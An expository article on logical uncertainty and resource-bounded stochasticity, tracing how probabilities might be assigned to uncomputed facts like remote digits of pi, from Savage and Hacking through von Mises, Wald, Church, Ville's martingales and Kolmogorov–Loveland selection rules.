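# Resource-bounded stochasticity and probabilities for uncomputed facts

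## Probabilities for facts that are already settled

Resource-bounded stochasticity is a proposed standard for when a reasoner may assign a probability to a mathematical fact that it has no time to compute. The $10^{100}$-th binary digit of pi is such a fact. The digit is fixed, no chance process chose it, and a known procedure would produce it, but nobody could run that procedure to the end. An *uncomputed fact* for a reasoner is a statement whose truth value is fixed but which the reasoner could work out only with more resources than it has had. The wider study of such cases is called logical uncertainty.

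The standard draws on the theory of random sequences, such as endless runs of coin tosses. Richard von Mises began this theory in 1919, and Alonzo Church recast it in terms of computation in 1940. From 2015, researchers working on the theory of idealised agents applied the same idea, with a time limit added, to sequences of mathematical statements. They hoped to resolve a difficulty that had troubled statisticians for decades.

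### The bet on a remote digit

The statistician Leonard J. Savage gave the theory of personal probability its standard form in a 1954 book. In that theory, a probability is one person's degree of confidence, as shown by the bets the person would accept. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), Savage described someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox.

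In the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) lists things about which a person might be uncertain: whether an egg is rotten, yesterday's noon temperature in Chicago, the infinite sequence of heads and tails from an everlasting coin, and the complete decimal expansion of pi. Savage calls the pi example a little anomalous, because a person could find out whatever they don't know about pi by thinking hard enough. In a footnote, Savage goes further and concludes that a logical person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". For that reason, Savage doubted that the mathematician George Pólya's programme, a theory of how probable conjectures are, could ever become truly formal.

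The conclusion follows from very little. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives three rules that define a coherent assignment of probabilities. Logical truths get probability 1, logically equivalent statements get equal probabilities, and for any two statements $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B).$$

Let $K$ be everything the reasoner is certain of, including the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, and let $D$ be the statement that the $10^{100}$-th binary digit is 1. Suppose $D$ is true. Then $K$ implies $D$, so "$K$ and not $D$" is a contradiction and has probability 0. Since $P(K) = 1$, the third rule gives $P(K \text{ and } D) = 1$, so $P(D) = 1$. If $D$ is false, the same steps give it probability 0. Coherent probabilities can still express doubt about statements that the axioms leave open, but the axioms settle every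 digit of pi.

The assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes is called *logical omniscience*. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, points out that this assumption did no harm in the early applications, which helps explain why people accepted it for so long. Someone weighing a few hypotheses about a coin against twenty tosses can see all the logical relations at a glance. But a first-year logic student halfway through a truth table hardly seems irrational for being unsure how the last column will come out.

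This gap in the theory matters in practice when an agent has to choose between payoffs. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) offer an agent two options. The first pays the value of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of pi, and the second pays 0.6 for certain. Bayesian decision theory recommends only computing the digit, then taking the first option if it is 1 and the second if it is 0. Oesterheld and colleagues think the rational choice is the sure 0.6, provided that no feasible calculation predicts such digits better than chance. That seems right, but the obvious defense assigns a probability of about one half to the digit being 1, and the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1.

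People give such numbers anyway. Asked on the spot for the $10^{100}$-th *decimal* digit of pi, Yuan would assign each digit a probability of about 1/10, and expects others to do the same. Yuan argues that this should bother them, because nobody has proved that pi is normal in base ten, which would imply that all ten digits appear equally often in the long run. Even with a proof, the question would still be about one particular digit that nobody drew at random.

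### Hacking and Good

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He called the problem of the remote digit "entirely general", since it arises wherever a person has failed to draw a consequence. His remedy concerns the main argument for coherence, the Dutch book argument, which holds that a person is irrational if their probabilities commit them to a set of bets that loses money in every possible world. Suppose the digit is in fact 1. Someone who gives this a probability of one half will sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 1, and they lose 50 cents in every logically possible world. But as Pettigrew explains, the argument depends on which worlds count, and Hacking counted the *personally possible* ones, meaning those that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. For someone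 who has not computed the digit, these include worlds where it is 0, so the loss is no longer certain and one half is a permissible probability. Unfortunately, as long as both values remain personally possible, any other number between 0 and 1, such as 0.93, is permissible too.

The statistician I. J. Good called a probability *dynamic* if it can change through thought alone, without any new observation, as a chess player's estimate of a position changes after another minute of analysis. As Yuan notes, mathematicians hold opinions about how likely a conjecture is to be true, and a new theorem can shift those opinions even though the conjecture itself hasn't changed. In 1967 Good also proved a theorem on the value of information that is relevant to Savage's worry about the time and effort reasoning takes. Pettigrew uses it to say when ignorance of logic is blameworthy: a person should do the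 reasoning if the expected improvement in their later decisions outweighs the time and effort required. A new student may therefore have an excuse for doubting De Morgan's laws, but a teacher who has derived them a hundred times does not. An ideal reasoner, for whom thinking takes no time or effort, should be logically omniscient.

In the choice that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, an agent that assigns probability one half to winning a bet on the digit expects 0.6 without computing, by taking the sure payment. If it computes the digit first, it expects $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, so computing is worth at most 0.2. An agent that assigns probability 0.93 expects 0.93 by betting without computing and 0.972 if it computes first, so computing is worth at most 0.042. Good's theorem applies equally to both agents. It limits what computing is worth given the agent's probability, but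 that probability has to come from somewhere else.

Philosophers are still working on the framework and on the diagnosis behind it. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, extend the personal-possibilities approach to people who learn something false, including logical falsehoods, as can happen when a calculation goes wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz argued in 2026 that some apparent failures of logical omniscience are ignorance about words. For example, a person who wonders whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces may not know what "dodecahedron" means. Even if the bettor's uncertainty about pi is likewise ignorance of which digit the phrase "the $10^{100}$-th digit" picks out, the bettor still needs betting odds, because they can't do the computation required to find out.

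### Sequences, algorithms and running time

A natural source for the missing number is the record of similar facts. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, put it this way: if someone wants a quick probability for a mathematical question, and questions of its class have been true 25% of the time, an answer close to 0.25 seems right. To make this exact, put the statements in a definite order and write 1 for each true one and 0 for each false one. The result is an infinite binary sequence $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ Its *limiting frequency* is the number, if there is one, that the proportion of ones approaches as the count goes on:

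$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n}.$$

Some sequences have no limiting frequency. In the sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the proportion of ones swings forever between roughly one third and two thirds.

An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, and a sequence is computable if some algorithm produces its terms. The *running time* of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it takes, usually given as a function of the length of its input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time is at most a constant times some fixed power of that length, such as its cube. Computer scientists commonly consider such algorithms efficient, though other limits are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly consider what an agent can compute in $O(g(t))$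 steps at round $t$, meaning at most a constant multiple of $g(t)$ for some chosen function $g$.

Length here means the length of the input as written down. The position $10^{100}$ takes only 333 binary digits to write. An algorithm whose running time is the cube of that length finishes in about 37 million steps, which takes a laptop only a moment. An algorithm that takes one step for every position up to the one it wants needs $10^{100}$ steps and will never finish. So a digit of pi that is easy to compute in time polynomial in $n$ may be out of reach in time polynomial in the length of $n$. Oesterheld and colleagues use this difference by having an agent bet on the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi at round $t$. By round 100 the position has passed $10^{30}$, but its written length has grown by only one binary digit per round. They know of no result on whether anyone can guess the $n$-th digit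 better than chance in fewer than about $n$ steps.

A reasoner has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match the results, so that a quarter of the statements to which it gives 0.25 turn out true. Calibration is reasonable to ask for but easy to achieve. Someone who goes through the whole numbers in order and gives each a probability of one half of being even is perfectly calibrated in the long run, without knowing anything about which numbers are even. Prime numbers are a more realistic example. Yuan notes that a reasonable first guess for the probability that a large number $N$ is prime is $1/\ln N$, which is about 1 in 230 for numbers around $10^{100}$. Checking the last digit improves this guess. Six numbers in ten end in an even digit or a 5, and none of those is prime at this size, so the chance for the rest rises to about 1 in 92. The first guess matches the overall frequency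 of primes, but it is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

### Four questions for a criterion

Anyone who proposes a criterion for assigning probabilities to uncomputed facts must explain when it justifies a probability, what that probability is, whether it applies to a single fact or only to a sequence of them, and whether the reasoner can tell that the criterion applies.

Hacking's proposal answers every question well except the second, because it doesn't supply a number. It allows an intermediate probability whenever both answers remain personally possible, and it applies to one digit as readily as to a million. The reasoner can usually tell when it applies, since on Pettigrew's account nobody rules out a possibility without noticing. A criterion based on frequencies does supply a number, but its difficulties start with the third question. Oesterheld and colleagues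 hold that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on a claim such as Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They ask only that an agent learn over a long run of decisions. If the remote binary digits of pi are as patternless as they look, their agent must eventually bet on them at even odds, though it need not do so at the start. The fourth question may be the hardest, because a limiting frequency is a property of the entire infinite sequence. No finite stretch of terms can settle it, and for pi nobody has proved what it is.

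Under stochasticity, the probability of an uncomputed fact depends on a sequence of similar facts and on every way the reasoner could, in the time it has, select some of them before knowing which are true. If one of these selections has a different frequency of truths, as when selecting numbers by their last digit changes the frequency of primes, then the overall frequency was too crude and the reasoner should have used what it could find out. If every selection has the same frequency, then the reasoner can't work out in time anything that sets this fact apart, and that frequency is the probability to give. Garrabrant and colleagues state the condition in nearly these terms, requiring that the truth values contain no pattern from which one could quickly compute a better probability on some subsequence. Remote digits of pi appear to meet this condition, though nobody has proved it. The condition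 also depends on the reasoner, because a faster machine can make selections that a slower one can't, and the two could then be right to give the same digit different probabilities.

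## 1919 to 1940: frequencies that selection cannot change

The idea that selection should leave a frequency unchanged began as an attempt to define a random sequence. Richard von Mises, an Austrian applied mathematician, published it in 1919. He thought random sequences should be the subject matter of probability theory, as lines and planes are of geometry (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009, *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*). He made them infinite to keep the mathematics simple. Von Mises had games of chance, gases and population statistics in mind, and he refused to give a probability to any single event. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises’ Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, cites his remark that his theory has nothing to do with whether Germany will some day go to war with Liberia.

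### Two axioms

Von Mises called a random sequence a *collective*. He required a collective of ones and zeros to have a limiting frequency of ones, $p$, which he defined as the probability of a one. He also required every infinite subsequence that a *selection rule* picks out to have the same limiting frequency. A selection rule determines, at each position in turn, whether to include the term there, using only the position and the earlier terms.

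A rule may therefore take the terms at prime positions, or every term that comes straight after a one, but it may not take just the ones. *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness* (Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky, 1998) gives a less obvious example of a forbidden rule, which takes every term whose two neighbours are both zeros. Someone reading from left to right would have to look at the next term before deciding whether to take the current term, and by then they would have seen the current term too.

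Von Mises drew his second axiom from the experience of gamblers at Monte Carlo, who had tried many systems for choosing when to bet and had all eventually found that none improved their chances. He took this as a law about random sequences, much as physicists take the failure of perpetual motion machines as a law about energy.

The sequence $0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, \dots$ satisfies the first axiom but not the second. Its first $2m$ terms contain exactly $m$ ones, so the limiting frequency of ones is 1/2. But a rule that selects the terms at even positions gives $1, 1, 1, \dots$, where the frequency is 1, and a rule that selects the odd positions gives only zeros. The ones mark the even numbers. Assigning every number a probability of 1/2 of being even is calibrated, but the second axiom rules out that assignment.

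### How many rules to allow

If every conceivable selection is allowed, no interesting sequence can satisfy the second axiom. The German mathematician Erich Kamke made this objection in 1933. For any sequence with infinitely many ones, some increasing list of whole numbers contains exactly the positions of the ones. The rule "select position $n$ if $n$ is on this list" uses only the position, so it seems legitimate, yet it selects only ones. Another list selects only zeros. Vitányi concludes in *Randomness* that $p$ would have to be both 1 and 0.

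The logician Michiel van Lambalgen has defended von Mises on this point. Von Mises thought of a collective as produced term by term, so anyone choosing a rule has no list of the positions of its ones. Zaffora Blando finds this a fair account of von Mises's views but not a sufficient answer, since von Mises still had no proof that collectives exist.

One solution was to allow very few rules. Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each proposed much the same restriction, in which a rule looks at the last $r$ terms, for some fixed number $r$, and selects the next one if they match a given pattern. It is easy to write an algorithm that produces sequences whose frequency none of these rules change. A well-known decimal analogue is Champernowne's number, $0.123456789101112\dots$, which lists the whole numbers in order. Every block of digits occurs in it as often as it would in random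 digits, though anyone can work out the digit at a given position. Von Mises rejected the proposal because he did not consider a predictable sequence random. His objection is much less convincing for uncomputed facts, since the digits of pi are predictable in the same sense.

Abraham Wald, then a young mathematician in Vienna, found the answer that von Mises accepted. In the mid-1930s he showed that collectives exist for any *countable* set of selection rules, meaning one whose members could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. He argued that nobody could need more rules than that, because anyone who states a rule must do so in some language, and a language has only countably many sentences.

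The existence of these collectives follows from ordinary probability theory. If we forever toss a coin that lands on "one" with probability $p$, the tosses a rule selects are also independent tosses of the same coin, because whether the rule selects a toss depends only on earlier outcomes. The frequency of "one" among the selected tosses therefore fails to approach $p$ with probability 0. A countable union of events of probability 0 also has probability 0, so with probability 1 the frequency approaches $p$ for every rule on the list.

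Wald also showed how to build a collective. For a finite number of rules and a frequency of 1/2, the method is short. At each position, note which of the rules would select it. The first time a particular combination of rules comes up, write 1, the second time write 0, and go on alternating. Here are the first eight steps for two rules, one selecting even positions and the other selecting every term that follows a one:

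| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even position? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| After a one? | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Term | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From position 9 the pattern $11100100$ repeats, and half of its terms are ones. In each repetition, the even positions contain $1, 0, 1, 0$ and the terms that follow a one are $1, 1, 0, 0$, so selecting terms by either rule leaves the frequency of ones at one half. For an infinite list of rules, Wald introduced them one at a time, at intervals long enough for the frequencies to settle.

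This sequence is easy to continue, but it is still a collective for these two rules. A third rule that selects positions 1, 9, 17 and so on would pick out only ones. Whether a sequence counts as a collective depends on which rules are on the list, and Wald had left that choice open.

### Church's computable rules

In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed that a selection rule should be an algorithm. He thought von Mises's definition "too inexact in form" for a mathematical theory, and he objected that Wald's version depended on an arbitrary choice of formal language. Church argued that a roulette player needs a way to work out, before the wheel stops, whether to bet on that spin, so a system that merely exists as a mathematical function is of no use. Church, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had recently given equivalent definitions of what an algorithm can compute, which made his proposal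 exact.

To write it down, treat a selection rule as a function $s$ that takes any finite string of ones and zeros and returns 1 for "select the next term" or 0 for "skip it". Applied to a sequence $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, the rule selects the positions $n$ for which

$$s(x_1 x_2 \dots x_{n-1}) = 1.$$

Call these positions $n_1 < n_2 < n_3 < \dots$ The sequence is *Church stochastic* with frequency $p$ if

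$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \frac{x_{n_1} + x_{n_2} + \dots + x_{n_k}}{k} = p$$

for every total computable rule $s$ that selects infinitely many of its terms. "Total" means that the algorithm eventually gives an answer for every finite string. One such rule always answers 1 and so selects everything, which means that the definition already requires the sequence itself to have frequency $p$. Many authors consider only $p = 1/2$, the case of a fair coin, but nothing in the definition depends on that.

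A sequence is *Mises–Wald–Church (MWC) stochastic* with frequency $p$ if the same equation holds for every partial computable rule that selects infinitely many of its terms. A partial rule is an algorithm that may run forever on some strings. For example, it could decide whether to select the next term by running a search that might never end. If the search never ends, the rule selects only finitely many terms of the sequence, so the equation need not hold for that rule. Every total rule is also a partial rule, so every MWC stochastic sequence is Church stochastic.

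Wald's theorem applies to both definitions because there are only countably many algorithms. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, a coin with that bias produces an MWC stochastic sequence with probability 1. But Wald's method of building such sequences no longer works, because it follows a list of the rules. As Bienvenu and colleagues explain, no algorithm can list all the total computable rules without also including some that aren't total.

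### Why computable sequences fail

In fact no method of any kind could compute a Church stochastic sequence with a frequency strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that an algorithm $C$ computes $x_n$ from $n$, and that the sequence contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. Define a selection rule by

$$s(w) = x_{|w|+1},$$

where $|w|$ is the length of the string $w$. This rule ignores what the earlier terms were. It counts them, runs $C$ on the next position, and selects the next term if $C$ returns a 1. It is computable and total, because $C$ finishes for every $n$. It also keeps to von Mises's condition, since it never looks at the next term in the sequence but calculates it separately. The terms it selects are exactly the ones, so their frequency is 1. The rule $1 - s(w)$ is computable too, and it selects exactly the zeros, whose frequency is 0. No single $p$ equals both, so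 the sequence is not Church stochastic for any $p$, and therefore not MWC stochastic either.

This is Kamke's objection again. For a coin, von Mises could reply that nobody has a list of the positions where it will land on "one". That defense fails for a computable sequence, because the algorithm produces the list.

The argument holds for any overall frequency. Primes become so rare among large numbers that their limiting frequency is 0, but the sequence that marks the primes with ones isn't Church stochastic with frequency 0, because a rule that tests each number for primality selects a subsequence containing only ones. The only computable sequences that are Church stochastic are those with finitely many ones or finitely many zeros, which have frequencies 0 and 1 respectively.

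The binary digits of pi are computable, and they never settle into all ones or all zeros, because pi is irrational. They therefore fail Church's test, however patternless they look. This applies to much more than digits. Suppose an algorithm generates a list of statements, each of which can be proved or refuted from a fixed set of true axioms. A second algorithm can then search through all possible proofs until it finds a proof or a refutation of the $n$-th statement. The search may take longer than the age of the universe, but it will finish, so the truth values form a computable sequence. Church stochasticity can therefore never give the facts on such a list a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

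Savage had reached the same result from the rules of coherence. Church's definition puts no limit on how long a selection rule may run, and for facts that an algorithm can settle, unlimited time amounts to logical omniscience. The obvious remedy is to limit the rules' running time so that the rule in the proof is too slow to use. Researchers began to study such limits in 1971. Wald's repeating pattern already shows that a computable sequence can pass a restricted set of rules.

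### Ville's theorem

Jean Ville, a French student who had attended the same Vienna seminar as Wald, raised a different objection to collectives, that they include too many sequences. The French probabilists who taught him believed that we learn about the world from probability theory only through predictions that have probability 1 or close to it. The convergence of frequencies is one of many such predictions. Ville asked whether a suitable choice of selection rules could guarantee them all. He announced in 1936 that none could, and published the proof in 1939.

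His theorem says that for every countable set of selection rules there is a sequence with three properties:

- The limiting frequency of ones is 1/2.
- Every infinite subsequence that one of the rules selects also has limiting frequency 1/2.
- In every prefix, meaning every initial stretch of the sequence, there are at least as many ones as zeros.

A fair coin produces a sequence with the third property with probability 0.

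Bienvenu and colleagues point out that Wald's own construction proves the theorem for a finite set of rules. Within each combination of rules, the terms run $1, 0, 1, 0, \dots$, so the $0$s never outnumber the $1$s, and the $1$s lead by at most one. With $k$ rules there are $2^k$ combinations, so the $1$s never lead by more than $2^k$ overall, and the effect of this lead on the frequency vanishes as the prefix grows. A subsequence selected by one of the rules is made up of whole combinations, so the same reasoning applies to it.

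With infinitely many rules, a combination might never come up twice. Every term would then be the first of its kind, and the construction would write nothing but ones. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, avoid this by working in levels. At level $k$ they consider only the first $k$ rules, which leaves at most $2^k$ combinations. They let a position that some rule selects move up to level $k+1$ only after that rule has selected at least $3^k$ terms at level $k$. By then, the unpaired ones among the rule's selections number at most about $2^{k+2}$, out of at least $3^k$ terms. Their share is at most about $4 \times (2/3)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. (Their version of the theorem is the mirror image, with zeros that never fall behind ones.)

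### Betting against such a sequence

Imagine a gambler who starts with capital $c$ and stakes one unit on "one" at every term, at even odds. If the first $n$ terms contain $r$ ones, the gambler has won $r$ times and lost $n - r$ times, so the capital is

$$c + r - (n - r) = c + (2r - n).$$

The quantity $2r - n$ is the number of ones minus the number of zeros. In a Ville sequence it is never negative, so the gambler's capital never drops below its starting value.

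An argument of Zaffora Blando's shows that the winnings grow without bound. Suppose that they don't. Then after some position $N$ the lead has a lowest value $\ell$ to which it keeps returning. Each time it returns, the next term must be a one, since a zero would take the lead below $\ell$. The rule "after position $N$, select the next term whenever the lead equals $\ell$" is computable and selects infinitely many terms, all of them ones. This is impossible in a Church stochastic sequence with frequency 1/2. So if a Ville sequence passes all the computable rules, its lead must eventually rise above any given number and stay there, and the gambler's winnings grow without bound. In the repeating pattern $11100100$, by contrast, the lead falls back to zero after every eighth term. A gambler who stakes one unit every time gains only a little, but one who bets only when the lead is zero wins every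 bet.

These winnings come slowly. Because the frequency of ones tends to 1/2, the average gain per bet tends to zero. Winnings grow much faster if some rule selects a subsequence with 60% ones. Over a thousand bets with 600 ones, a gambler who stakes a fifth of their capital on "one" each time multiplies it by $1.2^{600} \times 0.8^{400}$, which is more than 500 million. Bienvenu (2008), in *Caractérisations de l’aléatoire par les jeux*, gives a precise form of an earlier result by Claus-Peter Schnorr. If a computable strategy makes money exponentially fast in the number of bets, the sequence is not stochastic. A computable strategy can therefore win on a stochastic sequence, but not exponentially fast.

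Ville proposed to test sequences with betting strategies in place of selection rules. His gambler may put any part of the current capital on either outcome and may change the stake at every term. Let $m(w)$ be the capital after the string $w$. Bets at even odds are fair for a coin with $p = 1/2$, which means that

$$m(w) = \frac{m(w0) + m(w1)}{2}.$$

For a general $p$, fair odds give $m(w) = (1-p)\,m(w0) + p\,m(w1)$. Ville called such a function a *martingale*, and he was mainly interested in those that never become negative, because the gambler never bets more than they have. A sequence passes the test if the capital stays bounded. Ville proved that for every property of probability 0, some martingale grows without bound on every sequence with that property. A single martingale can combine countably many strategies, since the gambler can divide the starting capital among them.

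Ville's *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)* (2009) contains a simple example. After $r$ ones in $n$ tosses, the gambler puts the fraction $(r+1)/(n+2)$ of their capital on "one" and the rest on "zero". Starting from 1, their capital after $n$ tosses of a fair coin is

$$2^n \, \frac{r!\,(n-r)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

If this stays bounded, the proportion of ones tends to 1/2, and its distance from 1/2 shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$. Selection rules guarantee the limit but put no bound on how quickly the frequency approaches it.

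The exact size of the fluctuations is the subject of the *law of the iterated logarithm*. If $S_n$ is the number of ones in the first $n$ tosses of a fair coin, then with probability 1

$$\limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{S_n - n/2}{\sqrt{(n/2) \ln \ln n}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{S_n - n/2}{\sqrt{(n/2) \ln \ln n}} = -1.$$

The number of ones thus exceeds $n/2$ by nearly the denominator infinitely often, and falls short of $n/2$ by nearly as much infinitely often. For a million tosses, the denominator is about 1,146. Ville's sequences violate the lower half of the law because their $S_n$ never falls below $n/2$, so the second limit is at least 0.

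This would take a long time to notice in practice. The chance that a fair coin's ones never fall behind its zeros is about 8% over the first 100 tosses and still about 0.08% over the first million.

### The replies of Wald and von Mises

Maurice Fréchet, who supervised Ville's thesis, presented the objection at a conference in Geneva in October 1937, as part of a general attack on collectives. Wald replied that critics had first complained that the theory excluded some sequences and now complained that it didn't exclude enough. He also questioned whether every long-run property was as important as the convergence of frequencies. He and von Mises both considered probability an applied subject, and in any one application only finitely many selection rules can matter.

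Wald nevertheless offered a repair. He called a selection rule singular if the set of sequences from which it selects infinitely many terms has probability 0. For example, one singular rule selects the next term if zeros have never yet outnumbered ones. On tosses of a fair coin, this rule eventually stops selecting with probability 1, but on a Ville sequence it never stops. Wald proposed that a *strong* collective must also be one from which no singular rule on the list selects infinitely many terms. Fréchet admired the idea but thought it spoiled the simplicity that had made collectives attractive. Bienvenu and colleagues add that it could make frequencies irrelevant, since a single singular rule could enforce every desired property, including those about frequencies.

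Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. He also admitted that he did not understand Ville's martingales. Van Lambalgen later argued that the theorem does not address von Mises's purpose, which was to justify interpreting probabilities as frequencies, and that the law of the iterated logarithm has no frequency interpretation. Zaffora Blando agrees that Ville showed only that collectives are not a good definition of unpredictability. Later authors therefore call these sequences stochastic and reserve "random" for stronger conditions.

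The defense is more persuasive to someone who wants a probability than to someone who has to bet. When a Ville sequence passes Church's test, no computable selection from it gives a frequency other than 1/2, so there is no better frequency to use. But a bookmaker who quotes even odds on every term will lose an unlimited amount to a gambler who always backs "one", although the average loss per bet goes to zero. The even odds are a failure if the bookmaker cares about the total loss, but not if he cares about the average.

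## 1963 to 2026: selection in any order

Von Mises's gambler has to take the spins of the wheel in order, but someone working through a list of mathematical statements can settle the hundredth before the first, because every statement is already true or false. Andrei Kolmogorov in 1963 and Donald Loveland in 1966 proposed selection rules that allow the terms of a sequence to be read in any order. Under these rules, the choice of which term to read next can depend on the terms already read.

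### Choosing where to look

A Kolmogorov–Loveland (KL) selection rule repeats three steps. It picks a position that it has not read yet, decides whether to select the term there, and then reads the term. Both decisions may depend on the terms it has already read, but not on the one it is about to read. Merkle, Miller and colleagues (2005), in *Kolmogorov-Loveland Randomness and Stochasticity*, describe the rule by two computable functions. The *scan rule* $\pi$ takes the string of answers so far and gives the next position. The function $c$ takes the same string and gives 1 for "select the term there" or 0 for "only look". After the answers $b_1 b_2 \dots b_k$, the next position and the next answer are

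$$r_{k+1} = \pi(b_1 b_2 \dots b_k), \qquad b_{k+1} = x_{r_{k+1}}.$$

A sequence is *KL stochastic* with frequency $p$ if the proportion of ones among the selected terms, counted in the order of selection, approaches $p$ for every computable rule of this kind that selects infinitely many terms. Nearly all the results concern $p = 1/2$. Church's rules are the special case in which $\pi$ always gives the next position in the sequence. Allowing partial algorithms as well as total ones changes which sequences count as stochastic under Church's rules, but not under KL rules.

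Suppose that $N$ is a 600-digit product of two primes, and that the tenth statement on a list is that the smaller prime factor of $N$ ends in 3. Working this out directly might take longer than anyone has. The five-thousandth statement is that a certain 300-digit number $q$ divides $N$, which takes one long division to check. If $q$ does divide $N$, the factors are $q$ and $N/q$, which settles the tenth statement. A left-to-right rule has to decide whether to select the tenth statement before it reaches the five-thousandth. A KL rule can look at the five-thousandth first, without selecting it, and then go back and select the tenth if the smaller factor ends in 3. Mathematicians often work this way, but each look takes them time, which the definition of a KL rule does not count.

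With unlimited time, the later answer would add nothing in this example, because a rule could factor $N$ without it. The digits of pi still don't count as random when rules can select in any order, since every rule of Church's is also a KL rule. The results for KL rules show what the choice of order adds when there is no time limit.

### Reordering, and selecting twice

Suppose an algorithm $h$ rearranges a sequence $x$ into a new sequence $y$, with $y_n = x_{h(n)}$ and every position of $x$ used exactly once. Any KL rule for $y$ becomes a KL rule for $x$ if it reads position $h(n)$ wherever it used to read position $n$. It then reads and selects the same terms in the same order, so if $x$ is KL stochastic, $y$ is too. A criterion for uncomputed facts should have this property, because mathematical facts have no natural order, and it would be odd if a fact's probability depended on its place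 in a list.

Merkle (2003), in *The Kolmogorov-Loveland stochastic sequences are not closed under selecting subsequences*, gives a new proof that a computable reordering can turn an MWC stochastic sequence into one that is not MWC stochastic. The original sequence can't be KL stochastic, because computable reordering preserves KL stochasticity and every KL stochastic sequence is MWC stochastic, so KL stochasticity is strictly stronger than MWC stochasticity.

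The main theorem of that paper shows that an ordinary left-to-right computable rule can select a subsequence that is not KL stochastic from a sequence that is. The subsequence has the right overall frequency, but a KL rule can select a part of it that does not.

This can't happen with left-to-right rules alone. If one of them selects from the sequence and another selects from the result, a single left-to-right rule can do both in one pass. Two KL rules do not always combine this way. Suppose the later rule starts with the tenth term of the subsequence. To find where that term is in the original sequence, a combined rule has to run the earlier rule and read the first nine selected terms, after which it can no longer select them.

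So the same facts can pass the test as part of a long list and fail it as a list of their own. The different results are reasonable, because the shorter list lets a reader go straight to its tenth term, which the full list doesn't allow.

### Coins with a fading bias

KL stochasticity only restricts frequencies, and a gambler can win a lot by betting on a sequence that satisfies it. Michiel van Lambalgen and Alexander Shen showed this in the late 1980s with coins whose bias slowly disappears. In a version that Merkle and colleagues use, the positions fall into consecutive intervals, numbered from $r = 2$. Interval $r$ has $6r^3$ positions, and at each we toss a coin that gives a one with probability $1/2 + 1/r$. Interval 100 has six million tosses, each with a 51% chance of a one.

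With probability 1 the result is KL stochastic with frequency 1/2. A KL rule reads each position at most once, and only finitely many positions have a bias above any given size. So whatever order the rule reads them in, the biases at the positions it selects approach 0, and the frequency of ones among the selected bits approaches 1/2.

Now let a gambler put 2% of their capital on "one" at every toss in interval 100. If 51% of the tosses come up "one", the capital grows by a factor of

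$$1.02^{3{,}060{,}000} \times 0.98^{2{,}940{,}000} \approx 10^{521}.$$

Betting the fraction $2/r$ in each interval $r$ makes the capital very roughly $e^{4.9\sqrt{n}}$ after $n$ tosses. This grows faster than any power of $n$ but slower than any true exponential, as it must on a stochastic sequence.

These sequences also do not meet the standard definition of randomness, which the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf published in 1966. A *Martin-Löf test* has infinitely many levels $U_1, U_2, U_3, \dots$, each a set of sequences. A sequence of fair coin tosses belongs to $U_m$ with probability at most $2^{-m}$. A single algorithm, given $m$, lists finite strings, and $U_m$ is the set of all sequences that begin with one of them. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every level, and it is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no test.

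For the fading coins, a suitable level $m$ contains, for each starting interval $r$, the sequences with more ones than zeros in each of the $m + r$ intervals from there on. With a fair coin, the chance of more ones than zeros in one interval is at most 1/2, so all these sequences together have probability at most

$$\sum_{r \ge 2} 2^{-(m+r)} < 2^{-m}.$$

With probability 1, tosses of the fading coins have more ones in every interval from some point on, so they belong to every level. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is KL stochastic, but this example shows that the converse is false.

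In *Feasible Reductions to Kolmogorov-Loveland Stochastic Sequences*, Lutz and Schweizer proved that for every binary sequence $A$ there is a KL stochastic sequence from which an algorithm can compute $A$ in polynomial time. Fading coins suggest how this is possible. If the coins in interval $r$ lean towards "one" when the $r$-th term of $A$ is 1 and towards "zero" when it is 0, a majority count in each interval recovers $A$ apart from finitely many errors. $A$ could even record which computer programs eventually stop, which no algorithm can decide in general, and every computable selection of single terms from the KL stochastic sequence would still have a frequency of 1/2.

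In *Independence Properties of Algorithmically Random Sequences*, Kautz (2003) considers KL rules with a bound on their computation, whose selections correspond to the queries a time-limited machine makes to a sequence. If the sequence is Martin-Löf random, the terms that such a rule leaves out stay random even relative to all the terms it selects, so looking up any number of terms doesn't help the machine predict the rest.

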